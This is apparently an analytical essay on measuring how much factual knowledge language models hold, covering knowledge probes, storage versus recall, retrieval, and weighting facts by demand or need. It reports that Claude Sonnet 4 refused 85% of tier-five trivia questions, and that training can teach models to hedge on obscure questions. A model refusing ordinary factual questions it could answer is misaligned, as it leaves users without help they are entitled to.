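Li used the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to test how far into the tail current models reach. The probes are 1,400 questions whose answers a model should not be able to work out from other knowledge, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted them into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models of increasing strength. Each question belongs to the tier of the weakest landmark that answers it correctly. Li dropped questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong.

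Li then tested 201 models. For 93 open models with known sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters added 15.9 percentage points to the overall score, which is the plain average of the seven tier scores.

| Tier | Landmark that defines it | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 |
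| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 |
| 7 | None of the six | 2.2 |

The 15.9 points are an average of the right-hand column that gives every tier the same weight. Scoring only tier four would make growth in size look nearly twice as useful, and scoring only tier seven would make it look almost useless.

The easy tiers no longer separate the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% on tier six. The best models score about 22% to 28% on tier seven. If GPT-5.5 is in that range, it must average about 97% on the first five tiers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, scored 16.5% on tier six when it answered directly and 46.4% when it generated reasoning first.

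Newer models were not reliably better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain at a fixed size was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li contrasts this with reasoning tests, on which small models have improved quickly. Better training can teach a small model to reason, but it apparently does little to increase the number of facts the model can store.

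### Fame is not the same as frequency

Researchers who cannot count documents measure popularity instead, using page views, votes, hyperlinks, the number of facts a database lists about an entity, or the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Some of these measures predict knowledge better than others. For 557 of Li's questions, the number of language editions correlated at 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly. For the 78 questions with page-view data, page views correlated at 0.77, and the number of editions did not improve the prediction once page views were known.

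These measures describe entities, but a coverage measure counts facts. Thousands of documents name a famous bridge, but only a small fraction of them give the year it opened. Li compared questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask for its founding year.

| Wikipedia editions covering the entity | Average share of models that know the name | Average share that know the year |
|---|---|---|
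| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% |

The last row covers only 39 questions, so the fall in the right-hand column may be due to chance. But accuracy clearly rises more with fame for names than for years. It also depends on the type of entity. Models score about 20 points higher on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and 31 points lower on those of towns and other places. Li's explanation is that bibliographies are full of dates, while a town's founding date usually appears in one paragraph of its history and almost everything else written about the town omits it.

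Citation counts and the h-index, another measure of a researcher's publication record, together explain only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognise a researcher. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000 citations but whose name is associated with FlashAttention, a widely used piece of software. Only 18% of the models recognised Dan Suciu, who had 24,000 citations.

Li concludes that a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many training documents state that fact and tie it to the right name, but Li inferred this without counting the documents. Kandpal and colleagues did count them, so their evidence is better. They found that when fewer than five documents mentioned the question's entity and the answer's entity together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues have since refined the counting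 by labelling entity mentions in the training text, which catches references that a search for the exact name would miss.

A weight based on an entity's popularity is therefore too coarse. It would give a bridge's opening year the same weight as its name, although people write about the two, and probably ask about them, at very different rates. Mallen and colleagues and Gu and colleagues use page views to estimate how much people write about a subject, but page views measure how often people look it up. Models also know the most-viewed subjects best, so a coverage measure weighted by page views puts most of its weight where models are strongest.

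### Objections to the probes

The tiers reflect how difficult facts are for particular models, which may not match how rare the facts are in the world. Tier six consists of facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro answers correctly and Kimi K2.5 does not, so Gemini's score on it (up to 94% within its family) is meaningless, and Li leaves the family out of the main comparison. Four of the six landmarks are Qwen models, so a fact that was common in Qwen's training text but rare elsewhere would be placed in an easy tier.

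Many of the hard questions were also ambiguous. "In what year was Putnam founded?" has no single answer because several places are called Putnam, and a question about a researcher with a common name may fit several people. An automated check flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, mostly in the harder tiers. Removing them changed the estimate for each leading model by less than 5%, so they seem to have added more noise than bias. Some reference answers were also wrong, which is a common problem with rare facts.

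The objection with the largest effect concerned scoring. The first version of the study subtracted points for wrong answers. On tier seven, these penalties cancelled out the points for correct answers, so every model scored close to zero and appeared to know none of the facts. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the code did not score answers the way the paper described, and that results for the leading models depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

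Li revised the study in response, removing the ambiguous questions and the penalty for wrong answers. The test was originally meant to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, and Li now gives those estimates as wide ranges. The range for GPT-5.5, for example, is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

The new rule has its own drawback, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that knows nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the tier-five questions while the older model refused 15%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost a fifth of the facts, so scores for cautious models are best read as lower limits on what they know.

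### Stored but hard to recall

None of this shows whether a model that fails on a rare fact has stored it. The WikiProfile benchmark of Calderon and colleagues applies the two rules described earlier. It tests storage with the passage that leads up to a fact, and recall with plain questions. Its 2,150 facts come from Wikipedia. The pipeline that built it started from 10,000 pages, selected facts that should be hard to guess, and discarded any fact with even one ambiguous question.

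The strongest of the 13 models, from the Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. When they answered without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Larger size mostly helped models encode more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

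Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Share of encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

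Multiplying the rows gives the share of all facts that the model can produce. Without thinking, the model produces about 84% of the facts for popular pages and 60% for rare ones. If it stored every rare fact but recalled them no better, the 60% would rise to only 63%. If it instead recalled its stored rare facts as well as it recalls popular ones, the 60% would rise to 80%. With thinking, the model produces about 95% of the popular facts and 79% of the rare ones.

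Calderon and colleagues doubt that thinking helps by letting a model work out answers it never stored, since the facts need no chain of reasoning. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Results from reversed questions also suggest that models encode facts they fail to recall. GPT-5 did worse when asked for the subject of a fact than for the object (74% against 82.9%), but when the reversed questions were multiple-choice, most models easily recognised answers they could not produce.

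However, the two rules exaggerate the contrast. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each prompt about a fact, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of the two encoding prompts 99% of the time, but all four plain questions only 66% of the time. Similarly, pass rates of 96% on single questions about popular facts and 89% on rare ones would give recall rates of 85% and 63%, close to those in the table. A model's answers about the same fact are not really independent, so this cannot be the full explanation. But a user who asks a single question would probably notice a gap of less than 21 points between popular and rare facts.

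A model can also store a rare fact but fail to give it in an answer, for reasons that neither rule isolates. Badhe and colleagues list several. Training that rewards safe and helpful answers can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions, and common methods of generating text discard unlikely words, which may include the correct but unusual name.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Li treats a low score as a sign that a model has run out of room for facts. Calderon and colleagues find that the best models have stored nearly everything they were tested on and that recall is the bottleneck. The studies test different facts in different ways, so these conclusions don't necessarily conflict.

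Even WikiProfile's rare facts are in Wikipedia, which developers probably prioritize in training, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other sources. Li's hardest tiers include computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and the web may have little about them beyond a few papers. The threshold theory would predict that a large model stores most of WikiProfile's rare facts but few facts about these scientists. The BeQu results also fit the theory, since they showed only moderate differences by popularity among entities with substantial Wikipedia articles.

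The difference in sources can't be the whole explanation, because Li also took hundreds of questions from Wikidata, choosing the entities by their Wikipedia page views. But Li asks one plain question per fact, with no preceding passage. A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it, and the probes can't distinguish between the two.

Thinking raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on tier six from 16.5% to 46.4%. If thinking mostly recovers stored facts, this suggests that the model had already stored many of the facts in that tier. Li found that the benefit vanishes on tier seven, as one would expect if those facts are not stored. This evidence is weak, because thinking also changes how readily a model guesses, and it raised the overall score by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models.

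The best models have probably stored most of what Wikipedia says and mainly have trouble recalling it. At some point beyond Wikipedia, they probably start failing to store facts at all. Giving models the passages that lead up to Li's tier-six and tier-seven facts would test this directly.

### What web search changes

A model that can search does not need to store every rare fact. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones. They were slightly more accurate on the rare facts, as people were.

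In practice, a search tool first has to find a paragraph that contains the answer. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top result from Contriever, a neural retriever that matches a question to passages by meaning. Accuracy on PopQA rose by seven points, mostly on questions about unpopular entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a small GPT-Neo model with search beat GPT-3 without it. Search corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 10%, usually because the retrieved passage did not contain the answer.

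There is some evidence that retrievers also do worse on rare entities. Kandpal and colleagues found that BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, was somewhat less likely to find the right paragraph when fewer training documents covered the fact. Mallen and colleagues found that Contriever, which matches by meaning, was better than BM25 overall but worse on the least popular entities, where matching the exact name seems to work better. Both studies used simple retrievers that searched only Wikipedia, so they are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would do when it can search the whole web and try again.

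Some entities remain persistently hard for newer retrievers to find, according to *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026). The study took random Wikidata entities and tested whether searching for a related topic would retrieve them, for instance whether "Romanesque architecture" would retrieve a particular church. Each target competed with 799 other entities for a place in the top 50. Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for a random ranking, and newer retrievers did better. The study did not sort entities by popularity, so it doesn't show that rare ones are the hardest to find. The test is also harsh, since somebody looking for a church would normally type its name.

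Frequency also affects how a model uses the text it finds. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradicted what they had learned, and the models tended to keep their memorised answer more often when the subject was frequent. They are more likely to follow the text on rare subjects, which helps if the text is right but makes them easier to mislead if it is wrong.

A system also needs a rule for when to search. Mallen and colleagues got their best result, 46.5% on PopQA, by searching only when an entity's popularity fell below a threshold set separately for each relation. Separate thresholds matter because a model may give a famous bridge's name correctly but still need to search for the year it opened.

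## Weighting facts by how often people ask about them

A demand weight makes each fact count in proportion to how often people ask for it. If 3,000 people a day ask for the date of Easter and three ask when a railway branch line opened, the date of Easter counts a thousand times as much. With these weights, coverage is the share of factual requests that the model can answer.

The best argument for demand weights is that a developer choosing between two models wants to know which one will more often have the fact a user asks for. A score with other weights can rank the wrong model higher. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a set of weights over levels of difficulty, where each question adds the same amount of weight to its own level. Two models can be nearly tied on a benchmark full of easy questions but far apart on the harder questions that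 matter for the intended use.

New weights help only if the test contains the relevant questions. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches tens of thousands of test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. A search for programming in Go found far fewer matching items than a search for programming in Python. If a test has no questions about Go, reweighting its questions won't make it predict how well a model serves people who use Go.

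### Demand is not frequency in text

Counting how often a fact appears in text is much easier than counting how often people ask for it. But people write about what interests them, which may not be what others want to know. Wikipedia is the best-studied case, because its page views are public and its editors grade the articles.

*Misalignment Between Supply and Demand of Quality Content in Peer Production Communities* (Warncke-Wang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2015) compares the quality grades of about 3.6 million English Wikipedia articles with their page views over four weeks in the summer of 2014. The seven grades run from "Stub", a paragraph or two, to "Featured Article". The researchers ranked the articles by views and worked out what grade each would have if the best grades went to the most-viewed articles. Only 218 of the 4,353 Featured Articles were among the 4,353 most-viewed articles.

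| Actual grade compared with the grade that demand calls for | Share of articles | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more steps too high | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| One step too high | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| The same | 62.5% | 21.9% |
| One step too low | 16.7% | 27.3% |
| Two or more steps too low | 2.6% | 43.3% |

If every article counts equally, the quality of Wikipedia's articles seems well matched to reader demand. If articles are weighted by views, over 40% of views go to a small group of articles whose quality is much too low for their popularity. Part of this contrast comes from the method. A heavily viewed article ranks near the top in demand by definition, so its quality can hardly rank higher. But the mismatch among the best articles is real, since 47% of Featured Articles were in the two lowest classes of demand.

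The mismatch between quality and readership also varies by subject. Articles about countries, pop music and psychology were often popular but weak, while cricket, tropical cyclones and the Middle Ages had many excellent articles with few readers. Ten Featured Articles were about members of the Australian cricket team that toured England in 1948. The article on weddings was among the most viewed but had the second-lowest grade.

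A language model learns from what people write, so its training text has imbalances of this kind. The Wikipedia figures don't apply directly to that text, because a grade is only a rough guide to the amount of text and models train on much more than Wikipedia. But a measure that took its weights from text would give a model a lot of credit for knowing about those cricketers, whether or not anyone asks about them.

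Wikipedia contributors respond to some extent to what people read. More experienced contributors tend to work on articles that are popular but weak, and individual contributors shift toward such articles over time, according to *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods* (2025).

### Demand-weighted completeness

The most fully developed method for weighting facts by demand comes from Amazon and predates today's language models. In *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base*, Hopkinson, Gurdasani and colleagues (2018) wanted to know how complete a question-answering knowledge base was for the people using it, and they had a log of those people's queries. They reasoned that a relation people use 100 times a day matters more than one they use twice.

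The method starts by splitting each query into clauses. A question about the spouse of the US president becomes two clauses, one that looks up the president of the United States and one that looks up that person's spouse. The clause about the president counts as one use of the relation "has president" for the entity "USA". Adding up all the clauses about an entity shows what people want to know about it. Hopkinson and colleagues illustrate this with 27 clauses about the United States. Suppose that the knowledge base holds the president and the capital but not the population:

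| Relation | Clauses | Share of demand | In the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has president | 13 | 48% | Yes |
| Has capital | 8 | 30% | Yes |
| Has population | 6 | 22% | No |

The entry is then 78% complete by demand and 67% complete by count.

Most entities get too few queries for this to work directly, and new ones get none. Hopkinson and colleagues therefore pooled the queries about all entities that belong to the same set of classes (for Barack Obama, these are person, politician, Democrat and writer). They then trained a small neural network to predict, from the classes alone, how demand divides among the relations. In their illustration, Obama's height accounts for 16% of the demand, his date of birth for 12%, his birthplace for 8%, his spouse for 7% and his children for 5%.

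A few relations account for most queries, so the method keeps only the relations needed to satisfy 95% of queries and gives the rest a weight of zero.

The completeness of an entity is the sum of the predicted shares for the relations that the knowledge base holds. To get a figure for a whole subject or the whole knowledge base, Hopkinson and colleagues average over entities, weighting each one by how often it appears in the log. If u(e) is the number of times people ask about entity e, and p(r | e) is the predicted share of those requests that concern relation r, the weight of a single fact is

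w(e, r) = u(e) × p(r | e)

This formula can give a bridge's name and its opening year different weights, which is impossible when weights depend only on an entity's fame. It only partly solves the problem of unseen entities. The method can predict which facts a new entity needs, but the entity adds nothing to the total until somebody asks about it.

Hopkinson and colleagues measured 58.3% completeness in a part of Amazon's knowledge base that they call unrepresentative. They could then look for the missing relations with the largest weights, such as birth dates, and calculate how much a new source would raise completeness.

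Hopkinson and colleagues also report scores of 0.700 and 0.850, which measure how well the neural network predicts which relations people ask about, not completeness. They compared the predicted list of relations with the list in the log and divided the weight of the relations on both lists by the weight of those on either. The average was 0.700 when every combination of classes counted equally and 0.850 when each was weighted by its use. The network evidently predicts best for the kinds of entities that people ask about most, just as language models are most accurate on popular facts.

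Weighting by use also reduced the network's lead over a simple baseline from eight points to three. The baseline, which added up past queries for each class, rose from 0.616 to 0.819.

The network's poor predictions of share sizes affect the 58.3% completeness figure more than these scores do, because the figure depends on the size of each predicted share. The overlap between predicted and actual shares was only 0.398, where 1 would be a perfect match. Errors may partly cancel out over many entities, but the 58.3% is best taken as a rough estimate.

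The same method would work for a language model if the tester asked the model a question instead of checking whether a relation is in the database. The tester would need a log of questions that identifies the facts people asked for. Amazon had this information because its software had already translated each question into entities and relations, although any question the software misread would have counted toward the wrong fact.

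### Real questions and generated ones

Testers who have no log of real requests often have a language model write questions from a set of documents. Such questions are spread over the documents much more evenly than real requests are. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured the difference for a chatbot that answers students' questions at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. For comparison, 89 students answered a survey about what they had recently needed to know, which produced 322 questions after duplicates were removed.

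The students mostly asked about a few practical matters, such as when the session ends. Their questions averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the generated ones. Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the generated ones. The generator overrepresented internships by a factor of about four and theses by a factor of about five.

Kucia and Gawlik could match 165 of the real questions to a page that answered them. The answers came from 53 pages, compared with 165 pages for the generated set, and the academic calendar alone answered 25.3% of these real questions. The top three pages accounted for 44.4% of the real questions and 15.1% of the generated ones.

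They then tested three ways of searching the pages, and counted a search as successful when the right page was among the first five results. Dense search matches by meaning, and hybrid search adds keyword matching. ChromaDB and Qdrant are databases that store the pages in searchable form.

| Search method | Generated questions | Real questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
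| Dense, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Always the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

Hybrid search was clearly best on the generated questions but not on the real ones. There it scored 0.018 below dense search in the same database, a difference of three questions out of 165, which is too small a gap to show that it was worse. Anyone who chose hybrid search because of its results on the generated questions would have got the slowest method with no gain in accuracy.

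When Kucia and Gawlik compared questions within the same category, such as scholarships or exams, results were still significantly worse overall on the real ones. A change in the weights of the categories therefore can't explain the whole drop, and the short, vague wording of the real questions probably explains much of it. A measure meant to predict how often users get an answer has to use their wording as well as their topics. The survey may exaggerate how short users' questions are, because people put less effort into a survey than into getting help.

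The last row of the table matters most for demand weights. A program that ignores the question and always returns the same five pages does as well as the best search method, because those five pages answer 54.5% of the real questions. The comparison slightly favors the program, which relies on knowing in advance which pages these students would ask for, but a month of logs would give nearly the same information.

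Demand-weighted coverage of facts works the same way. A model that knew only what is on those five pages would cover 54.5% of this demand, but 9% of the 53 pages that students asked about and 3% of the 165 pages in the generated set. So a demand-weighted score of 55% may mean that a model knows a good deal about everything people ask, or that it knows only a handful of popular facts. Publishing the score a model would get from knowing only the most requested items lets readers judge how much of the result comes from concentrated demand.

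### What people ask chatbots

For a general-purpose model, the obvious source of demand weights is the record of what people ask chatbots. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated tools to classify a representative sample of conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking the model to do something, and 11% as expressing thoughts or feelings. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of use over the study period, while writing fell from 36% to 24%.

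Those three uses still lead in 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which reports more than a billion users. Claude is used somewhat differently. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%.

A minority of these requests resemble looking up a fact. In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) classified 21% of user inputs in about 235,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 to 2025 as something a search engine could plausibly answer. The other 79% included fiction, role-play, image creation and editing. The searchable share fell over the period. Its true level may be higher than 21%, because they counted an input as searchable only if their classifier was at least 90% confident.

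Anyone who sets demand weights must decide how to treat requests that depend on facts without asking for them. A letter to a landlord can depend on tenancy law, and a story set in 1920s Vienna can depend on what people there ate and wore. If the model lacks these facts, the result is worse. Counting only explicit questions is easier but gives a narrow picture of demand. Counting every fact that a good response would use fits the purpose of the measure better, but somebody then has to identify those facts for millions of requests.

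The published data aren't broken down by individual fact under either rule. OpenAI (2026) explains in its first *Signals* report that, to protect privacy, it releases only aggregate figures for sufficiently large groups and adds random noise. That is a good policy, but it means outsiders can find out how much people use ChatGPT to seek information, not how many ask for the boiling point of ethanol. Yu and colleagues could read individual conversations because they used WildChat, a public collection, but its users reached ChatGPT through websites run by the Allen Institute, a research organisation, and may not be typical.

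Someone without access to chatbot logs could instead use published usage data to weight each broad topic, Wikipedia page views to divide that weight among the topic's entities, and a prediction like Amazon's to divide each entity's share among its facts. This assumes that people ask chatbots about the same entities they look up on Wikipedia, which nobody can check without the logs.

### People ask for what they expect to get

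What people ask a chatbot depends partly on how well it answers. If it is bad at a topic, people stop asking about that topic, and later logs no longer include the questions it would fail.

Suppose that users ask a model 80 questions about films, of which it answers 90% correctly, and 20 about local bus routes, of which it answers 20% correctly. It answers 76 of the 100 questions correctly. The users learn that it is usually wrong about buses and now ask only five bus questions. If its accuracy on each topic stays the same, the model answers 73 of 85 questions correctly. Its demand-weighted coverage has risen from 76% to 86%, although it has learned nothing new and bus passengers are no better off.

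Usage data suggest that people adjust to what a service offers. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of tasks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). After the release of a new image model in April 2026, the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8%. The timing doesn't prove that the new model caused this rise, but people probably asked for pictures less often when the pictures were bad.

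There is also some evidence that a model's answers influence what users say next in a conversation. Yu and colleagues measured a message's diversity by how far its meaning lay from that of the average message. When ChatGPT's answer was one standard deviation more diverse, the user's next message was about 0.5% more diverse. The difference is small, and the study shows only a correlation. The diversity of users' messages also fell as conversations went on, by 4.6% at the 70th turn. In a sample of conversations, people tended to ask follow-up questions about the previous answer, so a log contains some requests that users made only because of what the model had said.

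The best remedy is to take the weights from a source other than the service under test. Search engines, Wikipedia page views and questions to librarians reflect demand that the model did not shape, though what people look for in each still depends on what they expect to find there. Kucia and Gawlik's survey avoided the problem by collecting questions before the chatbot opened. Using the same weights to compare an old model with a new one also prevents a developer from raising the new model's score by discouraging users from asking difficult questions.

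None of these sources helps with knowledge that hardly anybody asks about, such as the fact that dropped cups fall. Weights based on need are meant to cover this kind of knowledge.

### Whose requests count

A log records what a service's current users ask. Anthropic found that about 30% of respondents to its user survey worked in computing and mathematics. This is roughly the same as that group's share of Claude use but far above its 4% share of US employment. Drivers, cooks and builders were underrepresented. Weighting facts by Claude's log would therefore give a lot of importance to what programmers want to know.

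Companies also leave some of their own users out of their usage data. OpenAI excludes people who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of letting it train on their data. Its latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 and excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI said in its first-quarter update that technical work was probably moving to coding agents. A drop in the demand weight of programming facts might therefore mean only that programmers had switched products.

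Newer users ask different questions. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's index shows that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, while questions about sports, products and home maintenance became more common. Over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. As a service reaches more of the population, its log becomes a better guide to general demand, but the log still omits people who don't use the service. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups can correct part of the imbalance if the log includes at least some of their members.

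Even one person's chatbot log contains only part of what they wanted to know. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, followed volunteers in the United States and Great Britain who let software record their browsing in February 2026. They divided each person's activity into sessions separated by at least 30 minutes of inactivity. Only 34% of the sessions that included a chatbot included no other web pages or searches, and people visited web pages more often before using the chatbot than after. Some had probably found the simple facts already and turned to the chatbot for the rest, although the data don't show whether the pages and the chat concerned the same task.

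The 34% average counts each person equally. Counting each session equally, which gives heavy users more influence, raises it to 38%. Demand weights depend on the same kind of choice. If one enthusiast asks 500 questions about steam engines and 500 people each ask one question about fevers, the two subjects get equal weight if we count requests, but fevers get 500 times as much weight if we count people.

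### When they ask

Demand also changes with the time of day and the date. Anthropic found that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and that people most often ask for news at 7 a.m. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, the share of conversations about taxes was eight times as high as on an average day in May. If coverage is weighted using a log from one week in April, a model that is strong on tax law could therefore rank above one that would serve people better for the rest of the year.

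Views of Wikipedia articles surge in a similar way. Warncke-Wang and colleagues examined 4,135 articles that were popular enough to deserve the top grade but didn't have it. For 46% of them, views rose significantly above the normal range at some point during the four weeks.

The kinds of facts that people want seem to be much more stable. When Hopkinson and colleagues tested their largest model on queries from three successive later periods, its score fell only from 0.712 to 0.708 and then 0.704. They chose an interval long enough for usage to change but don't say how long it was. The two results are compatible, since people may ask ten times as many questions about a politician in an election week as in a normal one, but still ask about age, height and spouse.

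The sensible response is to average demand over at least a full year, so that each season and annual deadline counts once, and to state the period next to the score. This works well for recurring events but less well for news, because the average reflects what people asked about last year, and the facts they ask about most next year may not exist yet.

### Facts that change after training

A model gets some frequently requested facts wrong because they have changed since it was trained. Few facts change like this. Most of what an encyclopedia contains, such as birthplaces, battles and boiling points, stays the same from year to year. But people often ask about things that do change, such as who holds an office, what something costs, who won and when the next term starts.

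Suppose an inventory has a million facts, of which 1,000 have changed since a model was trained, and these 1,000 attract 10% of all requests. If the model knew every fact when it was trained, its item-count coverage is now 99.9% and its demand-weighted coverage is 90%. If it can't search, it will probably give the old answers with full confidence.

The 10% is an invented figure, and the available studies give only indirect evidence for the real one. No fixed page could answer 49% of the Warsaw students' questions. That is an upper limit on the share that needed live data, because some of these questions were too vague or depended on the student's own circumstances. Fixed pages did worst on the most popular subjects, answering only 47% of questions about class schedules and 30% of those about courses. They could answer every question about the academic calendar, because it stays the same for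 a year.

Leaving out such questions makes the test easier to run but less informative about how well people are served. The best search method in Warsaw found the right page for 90 questions, which is 54.5% of the 165 that Kucia and Gawlik could grade but only 28% of all 322. The lower figure is unfairly low, because the right response to some of the ungraded questions was to refuse, ask for details or refer the student to a member of staff. Still, the gap shows that a demand-weighted score can leave out much of what people ask, in this case almost half of the questions.

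Changed facts arguably don't belong in a score that is supposed to compare how well two models learned from their training text. They lower a model's score a little every month even though the model itself hasn't changed, and a newer model will beat an older one merely by being newer. This objection is much weaker if the score is supposed to predict how often users get a correct answer, because a user who asks for the current prime minister has no use for the previous one.

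Two scores can serve both purposes. One uses the answers that were correct when the model's training text ended, and the other uses the answers that are correct on the day of the test. In the invented example, the model would score 100% on the first and 90% on the second. The ten-point gap is the share of demand that goes to facts that changed between the two dates.

Web search weakens the main argument for demand weights here. Most people who ask for today's exchange rate now use a product that can look it up, so a low score for parametric knowledge no longer means that they go without an answer. Demand-weighted coverage of parametric knowledge predicts how often users get an answer when the model relies on memory, but for products that search, it is a better guide to how often the product will need to search.

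## Knowledge people use constantly but seldom state

Someone who sets a cup on a table relies on the fact that unsupported things fall, and someone who hides a present after a friend leaves the room relies on the fact that the friend did not see where it went. People rely on such facts all day, yet hardly anyone asks about them or writes them down. A need weight reflects how often people rely on such a fact.

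People take so many things for granted at any moment that the weight needs a rule for what counts as relying on one. A workable rule is that a person relies on an item whenever they would have acted differently if they had not known it. The figures below are invented and cover a million people on one day.

| Item | Times people rely on it | Times people ask about it | Sentences that state it |
|---|---|---|---|
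| A dropped cup falls | 10,000,000 | 1 | 5 |
| A person who has left the room did not see what happened next | 3,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| The date of Easter | 5,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

A model that knew only the date of Easter would cover 99.9% of these items by demand and 0.04% by need.

The best argument for need weights is that other knowledge is of little use without these facts. To plan a surprise party, an assistant has to know that a guest of honour who is still outside can't see people hiding behind the sofa. No user would ask it to confirm this, so a test made from users' questions would leave it out.

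### Reporting bias

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| More frequent in text | Count | Less frequent in text | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes (as in "my eyes") | 18,455,030 | Spleen | 47,216 | 391 |
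| "Was late" | 368,922 | "Was on time" | 23,997 | 15 |
| "Won the race" | 66,011 | "Lost the race" | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| "Inhaled" | 984,613 | "Exhaled" | 168,985 | 5.8 |
| "Murdered" | 2,843,529 | "Breathed" | 725,034 | 3.9 |

Going by text alone, murder would be about four times as common as breathing. Mentions of crashes are also out of proportion to actual crashes. In 2006 the United States had 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes. The web text mentioned car crashes 0.4 times per actual crash and plane crashes about 7,300 times per actual crash. These ratios are rough because the mentions also cover other years and countries, but correcting for this would not close the gap of 18,000 to one.

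Gordon and Van Durme offer two reasons why how often something is mentioned in text can differ from how common it is in the world. First, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they leave out what everyone already knows. People mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Second, writers choose what interests readers, which can work against the first tendency. They often mention that somebody has brown hair, although it is common, because people care about appearance.

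Some knowledge may never appear as a statement. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include the facts that solid objects tend to keep their shape and colour, that people can't walk through walls, and that nobody can grab something out of reach. People learn such things through physical experience, often before they can talk. According to *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*, Douglas Lenat, who spent decades building a database of common sense called Cyc, defined common sense as the knowledge that an encyclopedia's writers would assume their readers already had. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its database contained only famous people from that time.

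Text frequency is therefore a biased estimate of need, not just a noisy one. For the most basic facts, frequency may even fall as need rises, because the more certain people are that everyone relies on a fact, the less reason they have to state it.

### How models learn what nobody states

Training favours facts that come up often in text, but a language model can also learn facts that people seldom state, because a sentence can depend on a fact without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" only makes sense if people normally have two legs, and the "but" in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme suggested mining text for such clues. Training a model to predict the next word encourages it to pick them up without separate mining, because knowing what people expect improves its predictions wherever a sentence takes that expectation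 for granted. The number of sentences that presuppose a fact is probably a better guide to whether a model learns it than the number that state it.

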